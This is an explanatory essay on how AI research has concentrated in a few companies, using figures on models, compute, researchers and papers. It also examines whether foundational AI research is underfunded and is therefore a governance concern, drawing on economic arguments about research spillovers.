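# The concentration of AI research in a few companies, and whether underfunded foundational research is a governance concern

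## How AI research moved into companies, and why that worries people

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to get computers to do things that normally take human intelligence, such as recognising a face or proving a theorem, and to understand the systems that result. Universities led this work for decades. Since about 2012 companies have taken over much of it, and a handful of them now train most of the strongest systems. Some researchers and officials think governments should respond. Others think the industry is investing in its own future and that everybody who uses the results benefits.

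To do AI research, a group needs computing power, skilled people, data, money and, increasingly, access to strong existing models, which together make up its research capacity. Computing power, or "compute", is the processing that researchers use to train, run and experiment on models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the program does well on examples. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability are called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

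### From universities to companies

Stanford University founded its AI laboratory in 1963, and Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, credit academics with inventing nearly all of the field's core technologies. But many researchers already worked in industry by the start of this century. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to census employment records and found that the share in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. They count every employer outside higher education as industry.

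The turning point was the 2012 edition of ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs competed to identify what was in a photograph. A team from the University of Toronto won with AlexNet, a neural network, which is a model built from layers of simple units loosely based on brain cells. Training networks with many layers is called deep learning. The idea was decades old, but such networks had been too slow for large problems. The Toronto team ran theirs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that perform many small calculations at once. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, the professor whose laboratory had produced AlexNet, sold a start-up that had grown out of it to Google and joined the company with two of his students.

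AlexNet's success changed what it took to compete in AI research. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) argues that before 2012, nearly all AI researchers used the same general-purpose chips and so competed mainly on ideas. The compute used to train the best-known models doubled about every two years. After 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, according to an OpenAI estimate that the paper uses. The first rate multiplies compute by about 1.4 in a year and the second by more than 11, an increase no university budget could match for long. DeepMind spent an estimated $35 million training a single program, AlphaGo Zero, to play the board game Go. That is more than a third of the $90 million annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world.

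To see who gained and who lost, Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Computer scientists publish their most important work at conferences more than in journals. Ten of the conferences dealt with AI. Ahmed and Wahed built a weighted mixture of the other 47 that had tracked the AI conferences before 2012, and used it to estimate how the AI conferences would have developed if deep learning had not taken off. They then subtracted the estimate from the real counts.

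Large technology companies published 44 more papers per AI conference per year than the estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 51 to 200 showed no clear change. Those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 about 6 fewer, a loss of roughly a quarter. So the universities that lost ground in this first period were the poorer ones, while the richest gained almost as much as the companies. Much of the companies' increase came from papers written jointly with university authors, which rose by 41 per conference per year, compared with 8 for papers by company authors alone. Each joint paper counts towards both the company and university totals.

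Ahmed and Wahed blame the "compute divide", their term for unequal access to computing power. Their evidence on timing is solid, because the effect vanished when they tested a false date of 2009 for the shock or replaced the AI conferences with software engineering ones. Their evidence that compute was the cause is weaker. They had only one compute figure per year, the same for every conference, so anything else that rose after 2012, such as companies' appetite for AI products, would fit the data about as well. The wording of the papers gives the explanation some support, since authors at lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods that need less computing power, and more about the cost of computation.

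The same two authors then joined Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a broader count, which the journal *Science* published in 2023. Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, summarises it for general readers, and the team's figures appear again, some of them updated, in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?*

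| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs' first jobs | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading AI conferences, counting any with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top scores on 20 standard tests, alone or with a university | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Industry's share has grown unevenly across these measures. In 2020 more than 60% of the conference papers had no industry author, but in 2021 industry built almost all of the largest models. Its lead was widest where compute mattered most. In 2021 its image-recognition models had, on average, 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. In Canada, academics' demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. The spending behind this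 gap was also uneven. US government agencies outside defence put $1.5 billion into AI in 2021, about what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

AI research has become much more expensive to take part in since deep learning's early years. In 2017, Google spent less than $1,000 to build its first transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Its 2023 model Gemini Ultra took almost $200 million worth of compute. Klyman and colleagues note that in the same week of 2024, Princeton University announced it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available for AI, and Meta announced it would buy 350,000. According to the United Nations University (UNU), companies produced more than 90% of notable new models in 2025.

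The gap between top pay in industry and in universities also widened. Akcigit and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2021, earnings at the level of the top 1% of AI researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. Researchers who left academia permanently then published 65% fewer papers a year and took out many more patents. The top offers have since become far larger. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found the same broad movement of AI talent to the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020.

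More recent evidence suggests that universities still attract AI researchers and produce much of the research. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes all of that growth to graduates who took academic jobs, a reversal of the previous decade's trend. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) reports that university authors working without company partners still write most of the papers in the four branches of AI it sampled. It finds industry's influence mainly in mixed teams, whose questions and working habits leaned towards those of the companies.

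### The argument in five premises

In other sciences, universities and large companies can divide the work. In pharmaceuticals, for example, Thompson told Eastwood that they split research about evenly. Academics look for new drug targets, which they can do at reasonable cost, and companies pay for the clinical trials. AI research is harder to divide this way. The transformer was a basic scientific advance, but researchers at Google developed it, and companies put it into products almost at once. Brookings concludes from cases like this that the companies ahead in products will also steer the basic science, and that universities cannot just do fundamental research and leave the rest to business.

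The case for public action starts there. Different writers stress different parts of it, but put together it has five premises.

1. **A few companies hold most of the research capacity.** The costs of chips, electricity, data centres and engineers come before any result, so they favour whoever can finance them in advance. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop on top of this: compute yields better models, better models bring in customers, and the customers' money pays for the next round of compute.

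2. **Some foundational research is underfunded.** Foundational research seeks general understanding or new methods, with no particular product in view. Much of its benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, so a company counting only its own return will buy too little, and on this premise public money does not make up the difference. Klyman and colleagues point to universities as the traditional home of slow, curiosity-driven work, and to US states that were spending on average 16% less on higher education a decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

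3. **Outside researchers depend on the companies.** A scientist who cannot build a frontier model has to study one on its owner's terms, or study something else. She may have every formal academic freedom and still lack the means to check what a company claims about its own system. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, add that people inside the labs work with models months ahead of anything the public can use, so outsiders are also late.

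4. **Concentration and dependence narrow what the field studies.** According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the organisations that command the compute also command the agenda of what gets built and evaluated. Nur Ahmed described one route by which this could happen to Eastwood: if companies set the tests by which everyone measures progress, younger academics will work on doing well at those tests instead of thinking differently. The premise extends to safety research, the work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

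5. **The resulting harm falls on people who had no say, and public action could reduce it.** Brookings gives the example of commercial facial-recognition systems, in which Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, demonstrated racial and gender bias in 2018. The people whose faces such a system misreads have no part in designing it. Researchers with their own resources, and with access to the companies' systems, could find such faults and offer alternatives, and governments could pay for the resources or require the access.

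The concentration of AI research is a governance concern. A governance concern is a problem that harms people who have no part in the decisions behind it, that those making the decisions lack the incentive or the right to settle alone, and that a public rule or institution could reduce.

The first four premises do not establish that conclusion. Even if a few companies do most of the research, some basic work is short of money, outsiders have to ask for access, and the field pursues fewer ideas than it used to, the companies may still have chosen the right ideas. The neglected ones might have led nowhere, and the public might have gotten better and cheaper tools from the arrangement. Thompson himself told Eastwood that industry's being better at AI research "isn't something to vilify". Academics everywhere rely on PyTorch and TensorFlow, free software for building neural networks that Meta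 and Google first developed. Brookings argues for a publicly minded counterweight to industry, but grants that none is needed where the companies' goals and society's coincide.

Particle physicists also do much of their work at a very few enormous laboratories, such as CERN near Geneva, and hardly anybody calls that a scandal. Ahmed has suggested an international body modeled on CERN as a remedy for AI, which would be much more concentrated than a thousand separate university groups. His objection must therefore be to who controls the resources and whose interests they serve, rather than to concentration itself. Those questions are covered under premise 5.

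Premise 5 has several parts, and the argument can fail at any of them. If the only losers are investors who backed the wrong laboratory, the harm has not reached outsiders. If companies would lose customers by ignoring a problem, they may have enough reason to fix it without a law. And even if the harm is real, governments have no useful role unless some subsidy, access rule or public laboratory would prevent more damage than it caused.

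Each of the earlier premises can also be true without the others. Foundational research could be underfunded in an industry of a thousand small firms, perhaps more so, since each would capture an even smaller share of the benefit. Concentrated industries can also produce foundational research. Ahmed and Wahed note that a few large corporate laboratories, including those of AT&T, IBM and Xerox, played an important part in producing the transistor, the laser and the graphical user interface. A researcher may depend entirely on one company's model and still be free to ask it any question she likes. Each premise therefore needs its own evidence. Figures on who owns the chips, for example, are direct evidence about the first premise but don't show whether anyone is worse off.

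## How concentrated AI research is, by models, computing power, people and papers

Companies build most notable AI models, but universities publish most AI research. Stanford HAI reports that companies built 87 of the 95 notable new models in 2025, and universities working alone built one. It also reports that universities wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, the latest year with data.

The first premise, that a few companies hold most of the research capacity, needs checking separately for each kind of capacity. The usual measure is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the few largest holders. Computing it requires choosing what to add up, which organisations to treat as a single holder and what total to divide by, and in AI these choices change the answer a great deal.

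### Models

Stanford HAI takes its list of models from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff choose the models by hand. A model can qualify by beating earlier results, by being historically important or by attracting many citations. Of the 95 models for 2025, companies built 87 on their own and five together with universities. A university built one alone, and other kinds of organisation built two.

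Companies built nearly all of the 95 models on the list, but the top three built less than half. OpenAI built 19, Google (including DeepMind) 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, which gives a top-three concentration ratio of 44%. Anthropic's seven models and xAI's five bring the top five's share to 57%. At least ten more companies built one or more models, and seven of those companies are Chinese.

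The ranking also changes over time. Google has produced 191 notable models since 2014 and Meta 86, but Meta produced only three in 2025. Microsoft ranks fourth over the whole period but does not appear in the 2025 ranking.

The list is not a census, as Stanford HAI points out. It counts a minor release the same as a company's flagship model. It also favours work that companies are best at, because beating earlier results usually takes a lot of compute. A university group that works out why a training method succeeds has done AI research but may have no model to list. The count is therefore good evidence of who builds leading systems, but much weaker evidence of who does the research behind them.

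Organizations outside the leading companies can sometimes get fairly close to their results with much smaller models. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, scored 78.1% on a 2025 American high school mathematics contest. xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters, scored 92.7%. Stanford HAI calls the two models comparable on several tests. That overstates the similarity on this contest, where the gap is almost 15 points, but the gap is much smaller than the difference in size.

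### Computing power

Chips differ in speed, so estimates of computing power need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the H100-equivalent, which is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't measure actual performance, which depends on the task.

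Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (the largest owners of data centres), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI traced chips from five manufacturers to their buyers, and its estimate misses some owners. The chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia alone supplied over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

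Companies that own AI chips don't necessarily use them for their own research. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose users include outside customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI therefore also estimates how much compute the frontier labs use, whoever owns it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), it concluded that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half the world's total at the end of 2025.

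That estimate was tentative, and the one for each lab has since become more precise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, has these figures for December 2025:

| Lab | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
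| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to about 6.13 million. The concentration ratio is that sum divided by the world's total AI compute, which nobody knows exactly. Manufacturers had sold chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips can't be used until they are installed. If installation takes three months, only the chips sold by the end of September, worth about 16 million H100-equivalents, were running by the end of December. If it takes six months, the figure is about 12 million.

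| Assumed delay between sale and use | World total (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five labs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 31% |
| Three months | 16 million | 38% |
| Six months | 12 million | 51% |

With the longest delay, the five labs' share is just over half in the September figures, so Epoch AI's "less than half" depends on how quickly chips go into service. The middle row, 38%, has the best support. The first row is too low because its total includes chips not yet in use, while the labs' figures cover only chips in use. The third is probably too high, since CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said "within weeks". The full delay may be somewhat longer than installation, because chip makers may record a sale before the buyer has the chip.

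The figures for the labs are also uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, which do not disclose how they divide their parent companies' chips. With a world total of 16 million, the five labs' share would be 27% if all were at the bottom of their ranges and 55% if all were at the top. Either extreme would require all five estimates to be wrong in the same direction. The cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting that compute could raise the share by up to five percentage points.

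Only Google and Meta are among both the five owners and the five users. All five users are American. Epoch AI believes these five had the most compute, but it has not yet published similar estimates for the leading Chinese labs.

Compute used for research would be a more useful measure here than total compute, because labs also need chips for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference, with a larger share for research the year before. Half of OpenAI's total is roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, about 2,900 times the 300 H100s that Princeton announced it would buy in 2024. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than the final training of its models. Lacking compute therefore limits how many ideas a group can test, as well as its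 ability to build a large model.

If the other four labs divided their compute the same way, which is only a guess, the five would have had about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for research, or 19% of a world total of 16 million. But most of the remaining compute probably isn't for research, since much of it is used to recommend videos, rank advertisements or answer customers' questions. Dividing the labs' research compute by all compute therefore understates their share of research compute. A proper comparison would use the total compute for AI research worldwide, which Epoch AI's figures do not include.

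The labs' share has been rising. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2025 alone it roughly quadrupled, while the world's total roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their own every year while the total tripled, their share would reach 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five.

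This is an illustration, not a forecast. The two companies' computing power cannot grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely, and total spending on AI data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But they can take over capacity that others have built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Deals like that further concentrate the use of computing power without changing who owns it.

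### People

Akcigit and colleagues have the best evidence on where American AI researchers work, mainly because they used papers only to identify researchers, and then tracked them through the wage records that employers file with US states. Many earlier studies tracked researchers through their papers, and so lost anyone who joined a company and stopped publishing. With wage records, a researcher who stopped publishing in 2010 still appears in the 2019 data with an employer and a salary.

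The 68% who worked in industry by that year include everyone employed outside higher education, including at hospitals, and researchers over 45 who left universities often went into health care. The shares at technology companies and at frontier labs are therefore far smaller. The study also leaves out people who have never published a paper, and frontier labs may employ many of them.

A small but growing share of academic AI researchers leaves for industry each year, about 2.2% around 2010 and 3.4% by the early 2020s. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. After 2017, the share of academics under 40 moving each year to large, established firms (those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other employers stayed flat.

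Akcigit and colleagues connect this shift to the transformer, which gives an advantage to companies with a lot of data and compute. That is plausible, but the definition of an established firm may also have contributed. Google was founded in 1998 and turned 20 just as the rise began, so the same job there could have been reclassified as a job at an established firm. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count as established.

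Higher pay explains much of the movement from universities to industry. Among AI researchers, the pay gap between the top 1% of earners in industry and the top 1% in universities grew fivefold between 2001 and 2021, compared with a 75% increase for scientists in general. The wage records understate industry pay because they omit stock options that employees haven't yet exercised. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, probably in part because the data include a growing number of PhD students and part-time teachers, who earn less than professors.

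Akcigit and colleagues studied what happens to people's research after they leave a university for industry. They compared these people with others of the same age, in the same field and year, who moved between universities. The study covered moves between 2004 and 2018 and followed people from three years before the move to three years after.

The 65% drop in papers among those who left academia comes from this comparison. Three years after the move, they were also 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year than those who had stayed in academia, and they obtained more than six times as many patents, though from a low base. They earned 63% more than the people who had moved between universities. For scientists in all fields, the same gap was 23%.

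Both groups had changed jobs, so the results don't simply reflect a difference between researchers who move and those who stay. The two groups' output had also followed similar trends before the move. The new jobs therefore probably caused much of the change, although some people may have chosen a company because they already wanted to publish less.

The employment figures end in 2019 and the pay figures in 2021, before ChatGPT. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, a yearly survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada, is more recent, but it covers all of computing and counts only new graduates, so its figures don't continue the earlier series. The association reports that, among new PhDs from US universities, 63.1% of those whose jobs were known went to industry in 2022, compared with 54.8% in 2024 and 61.4% in 2025. The fall between 2022 and 2024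 fits Stanford HAI's finding that new AI PhDs turned back towards academic jobs in that period. The shift seems to have been brief, although departments didn't know what more than a quarter of the 2025 graduates had gone on to do.

Universities may soon have fewer new computer science PhDs to lose to companies. Departments that answered the survey every year awarded a record 1,351 doctorates in 2025, about 50% more than in 2020. But most of these graduates started their degrees years earlier, and the number of new doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025, to 1,446. Between 2022 and 2025, applications rose by 88% from abroad and by 44% from within the country, so a lack of applicants did not cause the fall.

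Departments also lost teaching staff at every rank, with assistant professors down 6.6% and full professors down 5.4%. Total enrolment in computer science master's programmes fell by about a quarter, which reduces the fee income many departments rely on. The Computing Research Association expects fewer PhDs in the early 2030s as a result, with later effects on academic hiring and research. It does not say how much of the decline is linked to AI companies, and it mentions visa problems as one likely cause of the fall in master's students.

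People are harder to count than chips because a professor can work for a company and a university at once. Akcigit and colleagues count each person under their best-paid job. Professors interviewed for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether such joint posts were becoming rarer. One at New York University said they were, because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

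Top researchers move between frontier labs. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left it for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines within a year, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Such moves make it hard for any one lab to keep the best people to itself. They do little for universities, and the departures from Thinking Machines suggest that even rich start-ups have trouble competing for talent. A small group of companies can thus hold much of the leading talent while competing hard with each other for it.

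### Papers

Industry's share of AI papers has grown much more slowly than its share of AI researchers. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, industry's share of American AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points in two decades, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Dividing the shares of papers by the shares of researchers suggests that the average university researcher wrote roughly two and a half times as many papers as the average industry researcher around 2000, and about four and a half times as many by 2019. Industry's share of AI patents, meanwhile, rose from 86% to 95%.

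Stanford HAI's count is much broader, covering about 258,000 English-language AI publications worldwide in 2024. Government institutions wrote 12.4% of them, slightly more than industry's 11.5%. In the United States, industry's share was about a quarter. The count leaves out the many publications whose authors' affiliations are unknown. It also weights every publication equally, regardless of its influence.

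Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, and universities lead that list as well. Industry had 17 of the 100 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. These counts include only papers that companies wrote without outside authors. Stanford HAI puts papers by mixed teams in other categories, which is why Google's name can appear on seven of the 2024 papers when industry is credited with six. Some of the decline could therefore come from companies writing more of their most-cited papers with universities. The 2024 list may also change, since recent papers are still collecting citations.

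Any estimate of industry's share of papers depends on how joint papers with universities are counted. At a conference with 100 papers, 60 might be by universities alone, 10 by companies alone and 30 by both. Industry's share would be 40% if one company author were enough, 10% if all the authors had to work for companies, and 25% if each joint paper counted half for each side. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that joint papers had increased notably at leading conferences since about 2010. Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia had the most joint papers in 2017, and Alibaba had overtaken it by 2019.

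The decline in industry's share appears even under the broadest definition of an industry paper, which counts any paper with at least one company author. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) applied this definition, using language models to analyse 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Industry's share of the experimental papers, which made up 92% of the total, peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell notably. The 38% that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported for 2020, from a different set of conferences, therefore dates from around the peak.

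According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of papers at top AI conferences with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. A company can fund a paper that none of its employees helped write, so these figures don't measure industry authorship.

### Less publishing or weaker research

It is much more likely that companies appear on a smaller share of papers because they publish less of their research than because that research has become weaker. Companies built 92% of the notable models in 2025. OpenAI's compute quadrupled that year, and about half of it went to research and development. Industry also still hires most new computing PhDs. These figures don't directly measure the quality of the research, and a company can discover less even when it spends more. But it would be odd for companies to fall behind in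 research while building nearly all of the leading systems that come out of it.

Coakley and colleagues also suspect that, as AI has become more profitable, companies have grown reluctant to publish the research closest to their products. They suggest that what companies still send to conferences may be essentially academic work by people trained in universities. They also found that since 2018 papers with industry authors have tended to document their methods more fully than purely academic papers, which one would expect if companies now publish mainly what they don't mind sharing. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* offers a milder explanation, that companies are switching from conferences to quicker and cheaper ways of announcing results.

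Companies could also have lost share without publishing less, because the rest of the field has grown so fast. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. If company authors had appeared on 35% of 8,000 papers one year and 25% of 12,000 a few years later, their share would have fallen by ten percentage points while their papers rose from 2,800 to 3,000. Coakley and colleagues write at one point that the number of industry papers has declined, but the chart they cite gives percentages. On the list of most-cited papers, China's count rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024 while that of the United States fell from 64 to 46, so American companies may likewise have lost places to Chinese universities without their research getting worse.

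Counting industry's papers, rather than measuring its share of all papers, would settle whether companies publish less in total, but not whether their research is weaker. The best available design for telling the two apart is the one Akcigit and colleagues used, because it follows people whether or not they publish. Extending it past 2021 and breaking it down by employer would show each company's papers, patents and staff numbers together. If a company's researchers wrote fewer papers each while it hired more of them and patented more, that would suggest it was publishing less of its research. Weaker research would be the better explanation if papers, patents and staff all fell together.

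However, patents would miss whatever companies keep secret. Records of how many papers each company's researchers asked to publish, and how many the company approved, would help. Dated records of internal results would also help, by showing how often academics spend months finding something a company already knew.

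## What foundational research is, and what it means for it to be underfunded

Research is underfunded if it gets less money than would be best for society, not simply if it gets less than something else. Employing a mathematician to study why neural networks learn costs far less than developing a frontier model, but her field may still have all the money it can use well. Judging the second premise, that some foundational research is underfunded, therefore requires a definition of foundational research and a way to tell how much funding would be enough.

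### Understanding, use and time

Foundational research is slightly broader than "basic research" because it includes the search for new methods. The US National Science Foundation defines basic research as systematic study to gain knowledge without specific applications in mind. Applied research aims to meet a specific, recognised need, and development turns results into products and processes. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) puts American spending on research and development (R&D) at 17% basic research, 20% applied research and 63% development.

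Research can aim at both understanding and practical use. The economist Richard Nelson partly believed that researchers had to choose between the two when he wrote an influential paper on basic research in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) recalls that the history of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at AT&T's Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley went back to the physics to find out why, and the new theory helped him win a Nobel Prize. Nelson places such work in "Pasteur's quadrant", Donald Stokes's name for research that seeks deep understanding in order to solve practical problems. He places computer science as a whole there too.

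How soon research pays off is separate from its aim. Jones and Summers collect studies in which companies typically take about three years to turn R&D into a product, while academic research takes about 20 years to raise productivity in the industry that uses it. The further away a payoff is, the less it is worth today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1 million in 20 years is worth $377,000 now. At 15%, which a company might well demand of a risky project, it is worth $61,000. Slow research can therefore look unattractive even to a company that would keep all the returns.

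Companies also do foundational research. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) describes how Bell Laboratories paid Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson to do astrophysics because it was relevant to microwave transmission and satellites. At the chemical company DuPont, Wallace Carothers studied long-chain molecules with no practical objective, and his work led to nylon. Foundational research is therefore not the same as academic research, and the number of papers universities write does not measure how much foundational research society is getting.

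Four cases from AI are harder to place.

The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, which Google already offered as a product. But their research counts as foundational because the transformer was a general method that worked on many other kinds of data.

Scaling laws describe how a model's errors decline as its developers add parameters, data and compute. OpenAI researchers published the best-known ones in 2020. The laws apply to neural networks in general, so they too are foundational. They also help labs budget, because a lab can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and predict whether a very expensive model would be worth the money.

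Projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, have to be classified one by one. Working out how networks represent concepts is foundational research, but finding out why one company's chatbot keeps refusing harmless requests is product development, even if the researcher uses the same tools.

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a program that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. It is the easiest of the four to classify as foundational, because its goal is understanding, it is not tied to a product, and it may have no practical use for decades.

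All of this work can be foundational, but companies' reasons for funding it vary greatly. Google could use the transformer immediately, while hardly any company could say what it would gain from funding a theorem.

### Why a company may turn down good research

Nelson argued in 1959 that successful basic research often has practical value in many fields, while a typical company works in only a few of them. A company that funded such research would pay the whole cost but collect only part of the benefit. The rest is a spillover, a benefit or harm that falls on people other than those who paid.

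Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why private companies would spend too little on research. One is risk. Nobody can predict from the inputs what a project will find, and nobody will insure it against failure, because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed.

Another reason is that knowledge is hard to own. Arrow imagines a researcher who discovers that some metal resists heat. The discovery benefits everyone who uses the metal for that property, a rival who is inspired to test related metals, and the rival's customers. The researcher couldn't charge all of them under any patent system. Selling the information privately is also difficult, because a buyer can't judge its value without seeing it, and once he has seen it he doesn't need to pay.

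The last reason is that knowledge costs almost nothing to reuse, so any price above the cost of passing it on will exclude someone who could have used it. Even when an inventor manages to charge for a discovery, society gets less from it than it could.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, because its results are used mainly in other research, where their value is harder to predict and charge for than in a product.

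The argument fits into two inequalities. Let C be the cost of a project, P the return to the company that pays for it, and S the spillover, which is positive if other people gain and negative if they lose. All three are expected values in today's money. The company goes ahead if P > C. Society gains if P + S > C. A company therefore turns down research that society would want when

P < C < P + S.

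Suppose a lab could spend $10 million to find out why large training runs sometimes break down halfway, and the answer would save it $6 million. Suppose also that the answer would soon get out, saving a rival lab $6 million and universities and smaller companies a total of $9 million. Then C is 10, P is 6 and S is 15. The lab would lose $4 million, so it would not fund the research, even though society as a whole would save $21 million for the $10 million spent. A public grant of a little over $4 million would make the research worthwhile for the lab.

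A large spillover doesn't by itself show that research is underfunded. If the same answer would save the lab $12 million, the lab would do the work without a grant, however much other people gained. A subsidy would then only pay the lab for something it was going to do anyway. Google, for example, paid for the transformer, which is the kind of discovery with huge benefits for everybody that people often cite when they argue for public funding.

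A project that every company turns down may also find money elsewhere. Arrow observed that universities, governments and private individuals had always done most basic research. The inequality therefore identifies research that companies won't fund, but we have to check actual budgets to see whether anyone else funds it.

*A Science Funding Contrarian*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, examines Terence Kealey's view that public research funding does harm by driving out a larger amount of private funding. In Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde's model of the French economy, public research instead makes private research more productive and so encourages more of it. They assume that companies can build on public findings. That assumption seems right for AI, where much of industry's work started from academic ideas.

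Nelson later had doubts about his own framework. The inequality treats P and S as numbers with known odds, but in many of the cases he studied, nobody had imagined the path the research would take. He also thinks it misleading to explain universities only as a fix for what markets do badly. They have strengths of their own, and he had already stressed in 1959 that their researchers are used to making findings public.

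### How large the gap is

Economists have tried to measure the gap between private and social returns in several ways. None of the estimates below is specific to AI.

In *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated two effects of a company's R&D on other companies. It can help companies working on similar technologies, because they learn from it, but it may hurt companies selling similar products by taking their customers. These two groups only partly overlap, so Bloom and his colleagues could estimate each effect separately by placing each American company in both a "technology space" and a "product market space". They also used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which alter how much companies spend on R&D for reasons unrelated to how well their research is going.

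The gains from learning outweighed the losses of customers, and the gross social return was at least twice the private return. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the analysis to 2015 and estimated the ratio at about four to one.

A ratio like that suggests underfunding. A company adds projects until the next one would barely be profitable. If that next project would return two to four times as much to society as to the company, the company has stopped too early. But the figures cover all R&D, most of which is development. Jones and Summers add that such studies largely miss benefits that arrive late or in distant industries, as the benefits of basic research are supposed to. The true ratio for foundational work could therefore be higher.

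Jones and Summers avoid tracing individual spillovers and look at the whole economy. They imagine that the United States stops all R&D for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves a year's R&D spending, about 2.7% of national income. In return, it reaches every later level of income a year late, which makes it about 1.8% poorer in every year from then on. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent loss of 1.8% is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of one year's income. The benefit of R&D divided by its cost is then

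(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3.

By this estimate, a dollar of R&D brings the country $13.30. This accounts for failed projects and duplicated work, since the total cost includes them and they add nothing to growth.

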